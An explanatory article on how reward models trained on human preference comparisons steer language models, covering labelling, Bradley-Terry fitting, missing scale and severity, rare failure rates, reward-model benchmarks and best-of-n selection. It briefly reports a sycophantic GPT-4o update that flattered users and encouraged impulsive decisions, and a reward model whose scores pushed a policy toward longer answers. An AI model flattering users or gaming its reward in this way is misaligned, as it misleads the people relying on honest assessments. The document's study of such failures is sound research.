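# Reward models learned from human preferences: how they steer language models and which rare failures remain

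## Reward models, undesirable outputs and rare failures: the background

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers, with higher scores meant to indicate better answers. Developers train it on preference comparisons, each of which records which of two answers to the same prompt somebody (usually a person) chose. The trained network can then score millions of answers that no person has read, and developers use those scores to train the language model to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. The whole procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

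Training with a reward model makes undesirable outputs less likely. An undesirable output is an answer that breaks a stated standard, for instance by giving instructions for a crime or by flattering a user who needed an honest assessment. Trained models still produce some of these answers, though sometimes so rarely that a test of ordinary size contains none. The answers reach people anyway because so many people use the systems.

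### One prompt, many possible answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes the prompt and the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, define a language model by the product of these steps. With $x$ for the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is

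$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A language model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could give to a question, and researchers call the model the policy in this role. The reference model is the same language model before training against the reward model.

Suppose someone asks whether bleach and an ammonia cleaner can go in the same bucket. They can't, because the mixture gives off toxic gas. Suppose the network gives "No" a probability of 0.999 as the first token and "Yes" 0.001, and the rest of the answer follows from the first word. If a thousand people type the same question, on average 999 will get a sound warning and one will get dangerous advice, even though the prompt and the network are the same every time.

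How often a bad answer appears also depends on how the software draws tokens. Under greedy decoding it always takes the most probable token, so the bleach question gets "No" every time. At a setting called temperature 1, it draws from the network's own probabilities, so the bad answer comes up at its true rate. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five openly available, safety-trained models without using jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to defeat that training. With one greedy answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 draws per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five on both measures, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

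A classifier decided which answers were harmful, and over 10,000 draws even a good classifier has many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, that error alone would mark about 63% of requests as having produced a harmful answer. But if the classifier erred equally often on every model's answers, Olmo's result implies that these errors could account for at most 17.9 of Llama's 74 points, so most of the jump is probably real.

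### Why developers learn the score instead of writing it down

Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by a numerical reward, which somebody has to specify. This is easy in a video game with a score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives a harder example, a robot that has to scramble an egg. It isn't clear how to write the reward as a function of the robot's sensors, and a rough formula will often produce behaviour that earns a high reward but isn't what the person wanted.

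People can tell a good result from a bad one even when they can't define or demonstrate a good one. Asking them to judge every attempt would be impractical, since a training run can take thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked about a small sample of attempts and trained a second network to predict how people would judge the rest. They asked people to compare attempts rather than score them, because in some domains people found comparisons easier to give, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

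Text has the same difficulty. Researchers had long graded summaries with ROUGE, a formula that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) found that people preferred summaries from models trained to maximize a learned reward model's score over those from models trained to maximize ROUGE. The paper also points out that training a model simply to imitate human text does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice between synonyms.

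The method took about five years to get from simulated robots to general assistants. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of game-playing programs and simulated robots. Human feedback on less than 1% of a program's interactions was enough to train it on most of the tasks, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using 64,832 comparisons. People preferred the summaries from their model of 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times the size that had learned only by imitation. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues applied the method to the whole range of requests that customers sent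 to OpenAI. Their labellers preferred answers from the resulting InstructGPT model, also with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from GPT-3, with 175 billion.

The safety results of 2022 were more modest. Ouyang and colleagues reported that their models produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, the rate of invented information fell from 41% to 21%. Anyone could find failures like these by reading a few dozen answers. Special methods are needed for the failures that remain after several more years of such work, like the harmful answers that Angell and colleagues needed thousands of samples to see.

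### What else now supplies the reward

Developers now use other kinds of reward alongside preference reward models. For mathematics and code, they can compare an answer with a known solution or run it against tests, so they don't need a learned model of human preferences. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contrasts these verifiable rewards with rubrics, a newer kind of reward for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a language model checks one at a time, and the results are combined into a single number. Rubrics can be used for questions with no answer key, but the reward is only as good as the model that checks the criteria. Rubrics are also a form of AI feedback, in which a model does the judging that people used to do.

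DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has given up the classic reward model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based checks for tasks that are easy to verify and a "generative reward model" for the others. This is a language model that writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict, guided here by rubrics. The same network serves as both policy and judge, and training improves it in both roles at once. DeepSeek claims that this arrangement improves performance with only a minimal set of human annotations.

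Other developers have changed the form of the reward model but still train it on human comparisons. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's team trained a generative reward model on two collections of human preferences and a set of synthetic safety data. Citing earlier work, they say such models generalise better than networks built on the traditional Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. NVIDIA kept a similar human-feedback stage in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). *Each Prompt Matters* (2025) reports that Shopee, an e-commerce company, also trained its reward model on a fixed set of preferences, then froze that model before the main reinforcement learning began. Rubrics can also be learned from comparisons. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable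 LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to write the criteria and another to apply them, and rewards both when the verdict matches the recorded preference.

Anthropic and OpenAI publish less about their methods. In its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic lists preference data used during reinforcement learning but does not say whether the preferences came from people or models. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) mentions crowd workers who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and adds that their relative weights shape the result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (2026) lists material from users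 and human trainers among the training data.

This evidence doesn't establish how much of a frontier model's training relies on comparisons, but it suggests that developers still use them and that a network trained on comparisons to output a single score directly is now one option among several. Such a network is also the simplest case for tracing how a failure survives training. Much of the analysis also applies to a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, if that judge was also trained on comparisons.

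### Failure rate and its two sources

The failure rate is the probability of an undesirable output for a specified set of prompts, sampling method and judge. The judge, which can be a person, a classifier or another language model, decides whether an output is undesirable. Its role differs from that of the reward model, which scores outputs for training, and the two can disagree about the same answer.

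Chance enters twice. First a prompt arrives, and then the software draws an answer to it. Write $P(x)$ for the share of traffic that consists of prompt $x$, and $q(x)$ for the probability that an answer to $x$ is undesirable, which Angell and colleagues call the query-risk. The failure rate is then

$$F = \sum_x P(x)\, q(x).$$

A hypothetical assistant that holds ten million conversations a day, each with one prompt and one answer, would on average fail 10,000 times a day at a failure rate of one in a thousand, and ten times a day at one in a million. Even at the lower rate, if failures occur independently, a day without any would come about once in sixty years. Real services can be far larger. Angell and colleagues speak of billions of queries a day across language models, and a one-in-a-million rate would produce about a thousand failures per billion queries. For the same reason, Zhao and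 colleagues treat a one-in-a-million failure as a large risk.

Ten failures a day can come about in different ways. Every prompt might carry the same one-in-a-million risk, or nearly all prompts might be safe while a hundred conversations a day contain some unusual request that goes wrong one time in ten. The formula gives the same $F$ for both. If the risk is spread evenly, a tester can use any prompt but needs about a million draws to see one failure. If the risk is concentrated, about ten draws are enough, but only if the tester has found the right request.

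Most evaluations vary the prompt and sample only one or a few answers to each. Angell and colleagues object that this leaves the randomness in sampling almost unexamined. Prompt wording also needs care, because in their experiments even non-adversarial rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

### Rare answers and highly scored answers

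The rare tail consists of undesirable outputs too infrequent to appear in a test of ordinary size. The high-score region consists of the answers, good or bad, to which the reward model gives its highest scores. These groups are easy to confuse, but an answer can belong to either, both or neither, because how often it occurs is a separate matter from how it scores.

A language model might insult a user who asks a cooking question once in a million responses. That output is rare, but the reward model correctly gives it a very low score. Flattery, by contrast, can be common because it is scored too highly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, after training that included a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, validating users' doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began to withdraw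 it three days later. The company blamed a combination of changes and thought the users' ratings had probably contributed, because such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. Although that signal didn't come from paired comparisons, training with a reward model that scores a bad answer too highly also makes that answer common.

A rare answer can also become common during training. Suppose the reference model would produce a soothing falsehood once in a million samples, and the reward model scores it above every honest alternative. If training ever samples the falsehood, the high score raises its probability, and the next round samples it more often. Developers restrain this process with a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from the reference model, but the penalty does not rule it out.

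Suppose the invented assistant begins at one failure in a thousand, and its developers now train it against a reward model. How much does that training reduce the 10,000 failures a day, and how would anyone know?

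## Collecting comparisons, fitting the reward model and checking it

The invented assistant's developers must build a reward model before they can train the assistant against it. The model's scores depend on people's choices between answers, which contain very little information about rare failures.

### Prompts, answers and choices

In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT team took most of its prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. The team removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts from any one customer, and put no customer in both the training data and the test data. Labellers wrote the prompts for the first version themselves, because customers rarely sent plain instructions to the models of the time. The reward model's training data covered about 33,000 prompts.

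For each prompt, a labeller ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. Ranking saved a lot of labelling time, but comparisons from the same ranking overlap heavily. When the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together in one training step prevented this overfitting.

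Anthropic's researchers collected their data through conversations, as they describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). A crowdworker wrote a message, saw two possible replies, and chose the one with which to continue. In one version of the task, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies, a practice known as red-teaming, and picked the more harmful one. The answers came from three kinds of model:

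| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Language model before any preference training | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The best of several answers (usually 16), as scored by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with human feedback, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

Nearly all the harmfulness data came from the earliest model, so the reward model learned much more about the harmful answers an untrained assistant gives than about those a trained assistant still gives.

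People often disagreed about which answer was better. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, and a second group, who had produced no training data, agreed on 77.3%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, while chance would give 50%. Anthropic chose its workers for their writing quality and didn't filter them by agreement. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

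Disagreement between people limits how accurate any reward model can be, and their agreement rate gives a rough idea of the limit. Suppose two people agree 72.6% of the time. If everybody agrees on some pairs and splits evenly on the rest, no model can predict more than 72.6% of individual choices. If every pair is equally contentious, about 84% of people must be on the majority side each time (since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$), and a perfect model would be right 84% of the time. The actual limit lies somewhere between these two figures. In a separate experiment, InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of labellers whose data they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other labellers. These accuracies were at most about 14 points below the best possible on those labels, though they are low compared with those of most classifiers.

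### Turning choices into a score

The network usually starts as a language model, in which an output layer converts a long vector of numbers into the token probabilities. To get a reward model, developers remove that layer and put a single weighted sum in its place:

$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h(x, y) + b.$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the vector the network computes after processing the prompt $x$ and the whole answer $y$, and $w$ and $b$ are new weights trained along with the rest of the network. The InstructGPT team used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion could be unstable. More recently, in *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) started from an open model with 72 billion parameters and trained it for one pass over 82,000 pairs.

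The scores need some connection to the choices, and the Bradley–Terry model supplies it. Write $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The predicted chance of that choice is

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, and larger gaps give predictions closer to certainty. Training minimises the average of the loss

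$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores two answers to the question about bleach and ammonia, giving 1.2 to a clear warning and 0.4 to a vague one. The gap is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is 0.69, so the model predicts that a person will choose the clear warning 69% of the time. The loss is $-\log 0.69$, or 0.37, if the labeller chose the clear warning, and $-\log 0.31$, or 1.17, if the labeller chose the vague one.

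Each training step changes the weights so as to widen or narrow the gap, and the size of the push depends on how wrong the prediction was. For the pair above it is proportional to $1 - 0.69 = 0.31$ when the clear warning won, and to 0.69 in the opposite direction when it lost. Over many labels these pushes balance at the point where the prediction equals the observed share. If a fraction $p$ of people prefer the first answer, the average loss is smallest when

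$$r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) = \log \frac{p}{1 - p}.$$

With $p = 0.69$, the right-hand side is 0.8 again. When everybody prefers the same answer, there is no balancing point, so the gap keeps growing until training stops.

More data of this kind doesn't always help. Wang and colleagues also started from a version of the same 72-billion-parameter model that had already been trained on about 15 million preference pairs. This version did better early on, but with longer training the one without those pairs caught up and finished slightly ahead on the benchmark they used.

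### What the score leaves out

The loss depends only on gaps between answers to the same prompt. If somebody adds an amount $c(x)$ to the score of every answer to prompt $x$, the amount cancels:

$$\big[r(x, y_w) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x, y_l) + c(x)\big] = r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l).$$

The amount added can be different for every prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about bleach and subtracting 3 from the score of every requested poem would leave each prediction, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The comparisons therefore give no reason to expect a score of zero to mean the same thing for two prompts. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so its scores probably won't shift this much between prompts, but nothing in the data prevents it.

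This matters if the assistant's developers want to block every answer that scores below some threshold. A dangerous answer to one question might score 2 while a good poem scores −1, so a threshold at zero would allow the dangerous answer and block the poem. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that answers written by labellers averaged zero, but it applied the same shift to every prompt, which did not make scores comparable across prompts.

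The missing scale is harmless when training compares only answers to the same prompt. Wang and colleagues drew eight answers per prompt and subtracted their average score, which removes any constant added to all of them. The missing scale did cause a problem when they wanted to penalise answers that switched to another language, because the scores had no lower bound. They gave those answers a score 10 below the lowest in the current batch.

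The score also omits severity. The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably people prefer one to the other, not how much worse the other is. Suppose 99% of people prefer a smooth sentence to a clumsy one, and 99% prefer a correct warning about bleach to advice that would gas somebody. In both cases the best-fitting gap is $\log(0.99/0.01)$, or 4.6. Once the policy trains against this score, the dangerous advice lowers its reward no more than the clumsy sentence does, and an answer could make up for either with other qualities that add 4.6 points.

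Serious errors can even get smaller gaps than trivial ones, because they are sometimes harder to see. For example, an answer might give the wrong dose of a medicine in otherwise excellent prose. If four labellers in ten notice the mistake and reject that answer, and the other six choose at random between it and an equally well-written correct answer, the correct answer wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.85. The broken web links in Anthropic's data suggest that this happens.

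Some projects have asked labellers how strongly they prefer one answer to the other. Anthropic's team recorded the strength of each preference and left out the weakest ones, but gave all the remaining comparisons equal weight. One of the public datasets behind *Nemotron-Cascade* has ratings from −3 to 3 for how much better one answer is than the other. The researchers dropped the zeros, and the loss they report ignores the size of the other ratings. A developer could weight the pairs by stated strength, which would recover some of the missing information. It wouldn't help with the medicine example, since a labeller who doesn't notice the wrong dose won't report a strong preference because of it.

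### How many rare failures the data contain

Suppose the assistant's developers collect 100,000 comparisons, each between two answers to an ordinary prompt. At the assistant's starting failure rate of one in a thousand, about 200 of the 200,000 answers are undesirable, which is enough for a network to learn something from.

A particular kind of failure may be much rarer. At a rate of one in 100,000, the same data would contain about two examples, with a 13.5% chance of containing none. Yet an assistant that has ten million conversations a day would produce that failure about a hundred times daily. At a rate of one in a million, the expected number of examples is 0.2, and the chance of having none is 82%.

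Two examples also give little protection against labelling mistakes. If labellers pick the wrong answer one time in four, there is a 44% chance that at least one of the two labels is wrong. Labellers may well make fewer mistakes than that with blatantly harmful answers, but they may make more with subtle falsehoods.

Ranking many answers per prompt makes the dataset look larger but doesn't help it capture rare bad answers. At nine answers per prompt, 100,000 comparisons come from only about 2,800 prompts and 25,000 answers. If one answer in 100,000 is bad, the expected number of bad answers falls from two to a quarter. Each bad answer appears in eight comparisons, so the average number of comparisons involving one is still two, but they are more likely to repeat the same mistake.

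Developers can collect more examples of harmful answers by having workers try to provoke them, which was the purpose of Anthropic's red-teaming task. If workers could make one answer in ten harmful, 42,000 comparisons with two answers each would contain about 8,400 harmful answers, while ordinary conversation might have produced almost none. But these examples come from the attacks the workers thought of, and other prompts may lead to other failures.

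Another method is to generate the bad answers deliberately. Wang and colleagues had a strong model answer a slightly altered version of the prompt, which produced a fluent reply to the wrong question. They paired it with a proper reply from a weaker model. Otherwise, the better answer would usually have come from the stronger model, and the reward model could have learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. They also tried to have strong models write answers with subtle errors, where labels are least reliable, but did not succeed.

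### Separate harm scores, AI labels and rubrics

The problems with scale, severity and rare examples all come from asking people for one overall preference. Developers have changed this practice in several ways.

Developers can score harm separately from general quality. With a single score, a very helpful answer can make up for being somewhat dangerous, and labellers need a single instruction about what counts as better. The InstructGPT team told its labellers to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating the finished models. With two scores, a developer could keep both instructions and decide later how to combine the scores. A separate harm score can also be tested on its own.

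Collecting helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons separately isn't enough to make an assistant both helpful and harmless. *Constitutional AI* (2022) recounts that Anthropic's earlier project collected them this way, then trained one kind of assistant on the helpfulness data alone and another on both sets. The assistant trained on both was significantly more harmless. But Anthropic's team thought its red-teaming task had made it harder to get both qualities at once, because workers kept steering those conversations towards the worse reply. The team recommended that others have workers choose the better reply.

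A harm score would probably work best with yes-or-no labels instead of comparisons. If labellers mark each answer as harmful or acceptable, a network can predict the probability of "harmful". Adding a constant to its score would then change the predictions and increase the loss, so the scale is no longer arbitrary and a threshold makes sense. These labels are hard to get, however. The InstructGPT team at first asked labellers whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The team replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or encouraged violence.

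AI labels address the shortage of examples because a model can compare far more answers than people can. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic kept human feedback for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness. With ordinary sampling, developers would need 50 million comparisons to expect 1,000 examples of a one-in-100,000 failure. That is too many for a team of contractors but conceivable for a model. AI labels also spare people from reading large amounts of unpleasant material.

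The main argument against model-generated labels is that their mistakes can be consistent. People tend to miss errors in different places, so their labels disagree and the fitted score gap stays small. If one model does all the labelling and consistently misses some error, the labels will agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer, and the fitted gap will be large and point in the wrong direction. More labels from the same model would make this worse.

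Written rubrics can account for severity because the developer chooses how many points each criterion is worth. The developer can deduct a hundred points for dangerous medical advice and one for a clumsy sentence, regardless of how much people agree about either. A rubric can also name a failure that appears nowhere in the data. For the invented assistant, a criterion about toxic gases would work as well on the first such answer as on the thousandth, provided the model applying the rubric detects the problem.

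A rubric's author also has to think to include the relevant criterion. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the errors of rubric-based judging on a public benchmark using an existing taxonomy of rubric failures, and adds a category for errors that the rubric did not cause. A bad verdict can come from a poor criterion or from a judging model that misapplies a good one, and rewriting the rubric fixes only the first problem. The paper explores an alternative that gives the judging model written guidance called a skill, which the researchers develop on 500 cases from the benchmark and test on the rest.

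For the assistant, it would be sensible to use comparisons for tone, clarity and general usefulness, where people's intuitions are good and severity matters little. Yes-or-no harm labels or heavily weighted rubric lines would cover the few failures that the developers already know they can't accept, but not the failures that nobody has listed.

### Tests of a finished reward model

The obvious test is to hold back some comparisons from training and count how many the reward model predicts correctly. This measures how well it has learned the preferences of the people who supplied the data, on similar prompts. To compare reward models, researchers need a common set of questions.

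*RewardBench* (2024) was one of the first benchmarks for reward models. Each item has a prompt, a good answer and a bad answer, and the reward model passes if it gives the good answer a higher score. The items cover chat, reasoning and safety. Reward models improved quickly, and the leading ones now score above 90%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder than the original RewardBench. Most of its 1,865 prompts have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, which are unlikely to be in a reward model's training data. Models that did well on the old benchmark scored about 20 points lower on the new one.

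The best of more than 100 reward models averaged 84.1%, but its results varied widely by subject. It scored 96.7% on safety and 98.4% on telling relevant answers from off-topic ones, but 77.6% on maths and only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u". The safety result is encouraging, though it comes from 450 prompts, and on about 15 of them the model gave its highest score to a wrong answer.

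One part of the benchmark tests the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. It uses questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 2.1, "green" 1.9 and "violet" 0.4, while the wrong answer "brown" gets 0.1. The order is right, but the gap between red and violet (1.7) is much larger than the gap between violet and brown (0.3). A policy trained on these scores would learn to say "red" far more readily than it learned to avoid "brown". Malik and colleagues give a reward model credit for keeping the arbitrary gaps between correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong answers.

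Calibration is a more general test of the gaps. A reward model is calibrated if people choose the favoured answer as often as it predicts, for example 69% of the time when it predicts a 69% preference. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into bins and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often people chose the favoured answer. Suppose a reward model makes 1,000 predictions. In 600 cases it predicts 70% and is right 65% of the time, and in the other 400 it predicts 95% and is right 85% of the time. The expected calibration error is the weighted average of the two discrepancies, $0.6 \times 5 + 0.4 \times 10 = 7$ percentage points.

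Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, applied this measure to reward models from *RewardBench 2*. They converted each model's scores for four answers into probabilities that each answer was the best, dividing $e^{r}$ for an answer with score $r$ by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all four. Well-calibrated models tended to be accurate too. The two were most closely related on safety and relevance, and least closely on maths and precise instructions. The researchers suggest that answers on safety and relevance can be better or worse by degrees, whereas a small slip in a calculation makes the whole answer wrong. They leave it to later work to test whether better calibration leads to better training.

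Even a perfectly calibrated reward model could have the gaps described above. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no calibration test can detect it. Calibration tests also miss severity, because a 99% prediction can be equally accurate whether the losing answer is clumsy or lethal. Calibration is also an average over many answers, so a reward model could badly overrate a handful of them and still look well calibrated. Thies and colleagues illustrate the general point with weather forecasts that are too high in one season and too low in another, which can look perfect when pooled.

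Benchmarks and calibration tests use answers that somebody has selected. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) instead scores every possible one-token answer to a prompt that invites a very short reply. It does this for ten openly available reward models from the *RewardBench* leaderboard, with between 2 and 27 billion parameters. This gives a complete ranking of the answers for each model, so researchers can find strange scores without guessing in advance where they might be.

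Exhaustive scoring is practical only for very short answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a machine that scores a thousand answers a second, ranking every one-token answer takes less than two minutes. Ranking every two-token answer would take about four months, and every three-token answer over 30,000 years. A typical assistant reply has hundreds of tokens. Exhaustive scoring can therefore show that a reward model scores some single words oddly, but it can't rule out that the model overrates some paragraphs.

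### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

The assistant's developers care about benchmarks mainly because they help them choose a reward model without training a full policy on every candidate. The evidence suggests benchmarks are good for rejecting bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among the rest.

Wang and colleagues used *RewardBench* for this purpose. Reward models with low scores usually led to poorly trained policies, but the highest-scoring one did not always give the best policy. They suspect that the benchmark is nearly saturated, so that differences above 90% mean little. Their own reward models ranged from 92.0% for one with 7 billion parameters to 95.2% for one with 72 billion, but these two behaved very differently in training. The small one pushed the policy towards longer answers, and much of the policy's apparent improvement disappeared when the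 evaluation corrected for style. The large one kept answer lengths much steadier and gave the best results.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among top models, a higher score on *RewardBench* went with worse results after training. The paper offered its own benchmark, PPE, with more than 18,000 prompts. A negative correlation among top models can arise when their scores are near a benchmark's maximum, because the remaining differences reflect quirks of the test more than quality. This would fit what NVIDIA's researchers saw a year later.

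How well the newer benchmark predicts results depends on how developers use the reward model. The simplest use is best-of-n, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues found that scores on their benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results. The benchmark was helpful but less dependable for PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the policy itself. Results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy descended from different original language models, even if the reward model ranked near the top of the benchmark. A public ranking can't account for this because each developer has a different policy.

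In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in generative reward models, which write out reasoning that researchers can inspect. They took two models with nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks (87.9% and 88.5% on pairs from *RewardBench 2*, for instance) and used each to train a copy of the same policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on independent tests of chat, science, coding and instruction following, while the other collapsed.

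The difference was in the reasons the reward models gave for their verdicts. In one of the paper's examples, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic answer to a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic answer has bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement may learn to use more bullet points. On the same benchmark pairs, the reward model behind the failed run gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for the other.

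The researchers then calculated how well two measures correlated with the trained policies' average performance. One was label accuracy, which counts all correct verdicts, and the other was a stricter measure that counts correct verdicts only if the reasoning is also sound.

| Benchmark | Label accuracy | Verdict and reasoning both correct |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
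| PPE | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These results come from very few reward models; the paper names seven in its training experiments. With seven data points, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.5 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.37, and about 0.7 to 0.99 for one of 0.95. One disastrous training run could account for much of the pattern. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the reference reasoning and judged whether each explanation matched it, although the researchers checked its judgements against those of people.

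An experiment in the same paper gives better evidence that the reasoning matters. Lai and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reward model in two ways. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. When they also required sound reasoning, that share fell to 29.2%. The policy's average score across eight tests rose from 53.9 before training to 59.4 with the first reward model, and was modestly higher, at 61.7, with the second.

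A reward model that outputs only a score gives no reasoning for developers to check, but they can look for the same fault indirectly. For example, they can add bullet points to a worse answer and see whether it then scores higher than the better one. The style-corrected evaluation in *Nemotron-Cascade* caught a similar fault, but only after training.

Prediction is harder still when people want different things. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, built pairs in which both answers are good in general but only one suits the particular user. The best reward model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area. Scores on the benchmark correlate only weakly with training results, although the paper presents it as a faithful predictor of them. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two earlier personalised benchmarks.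 The comparison covered only six reward models, and unrelated rankings of six models will often correlate that well by chance. The researchers point out that they measured each model's accuracy precisely, on hundreds of examples per subject, but this makes the individual scores reliable and does not make up for the small number of models.

Developers of the invented assistant could therefore use a benchmark to reject the weakest candidates, then run short training trials with the others on their own policy. Those trials need a test that measures how often the trained assistant gives dangerous advice. The training results in the NVIDIA and *R-Align* studies are averages over chat, maths, coding and similar tasks. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 answers would hardly change these averages, so even a benchmark that predicted them perfectly would not show how common dangerous advice is.

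## Using the reward model to make bad outputs less likely

To reduce the invented assistant's 10,000 failures a day, its developers can use the reward model's scores to pick among several answers while the user waits, or to retrain the policy by reinforcement learning. Alternatively, they can use direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to the comparisons without a reward model.

### Best-of-n selection

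Best-of-n shows the user only the highest-scoring of n answers and leaves the policy unchanged.

Suppose that for every prompt, one answer in a thousand is bad, and the reward model scores every acceptable answer above every bad one. If the system draws $n$ answers and shows the one with the highest score, a user sees a bad answer only when all $n$ are bad. This happens with probability $q^n$, where $q$ is the chance that a single answer is bad. Two draws reduce the failure rate to one in a million, which is ten failures a day for a system that gives ten million answers a day. Three draws reduce it to one in a billion, or one failure every hundred days.

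These figures assume the same risk on every prompt. Suppose instead that all the failures come from 1% of conversations, in which one answer in ten is bad. The overall rate is still one in a thousand, but two draws reduce it only to $0.01 \times 0.1^2$, or one in 10,000, which means 1,000 failures a day instead of ten. Extra draws don't help on a prompt that the policy always gets wrong.

Perfect ranking is also a strong assumption. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a small gap is enough if the better answer scores higher. But the answer with the wrong dose of medicine scored only 0.85 below an equally well-written correct one, so if style alone moves scores by several points, a fluent answer with the wrong dose will often outscore a clumsy correct one. Selection can make a bad answer more common if the reward model scores it too high. However, no answer can become more than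 n times as likely as before, because the chance that it appears among n draws is at most n times its original probability.

Best-of-n takes extra computation in every conversation. With n = 16, the assistant would have to write and score 160 million answers a day to show ten million. Best-of-n therefore suits developers who can't change the policy's weights, who want to test a reward model before starting a training run, or who handle a small number of important requests.

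### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, so afterwards the assistant needs to generate only one answer per prompt. Zhao and colleagues describe REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms. It samples several answers to a prompt from the current policy and scores each one. From each score, it subtracts the average score of the other answers. It then adjusts the weights to make the answer more likely if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. Larger differences lead to larger adjustments.

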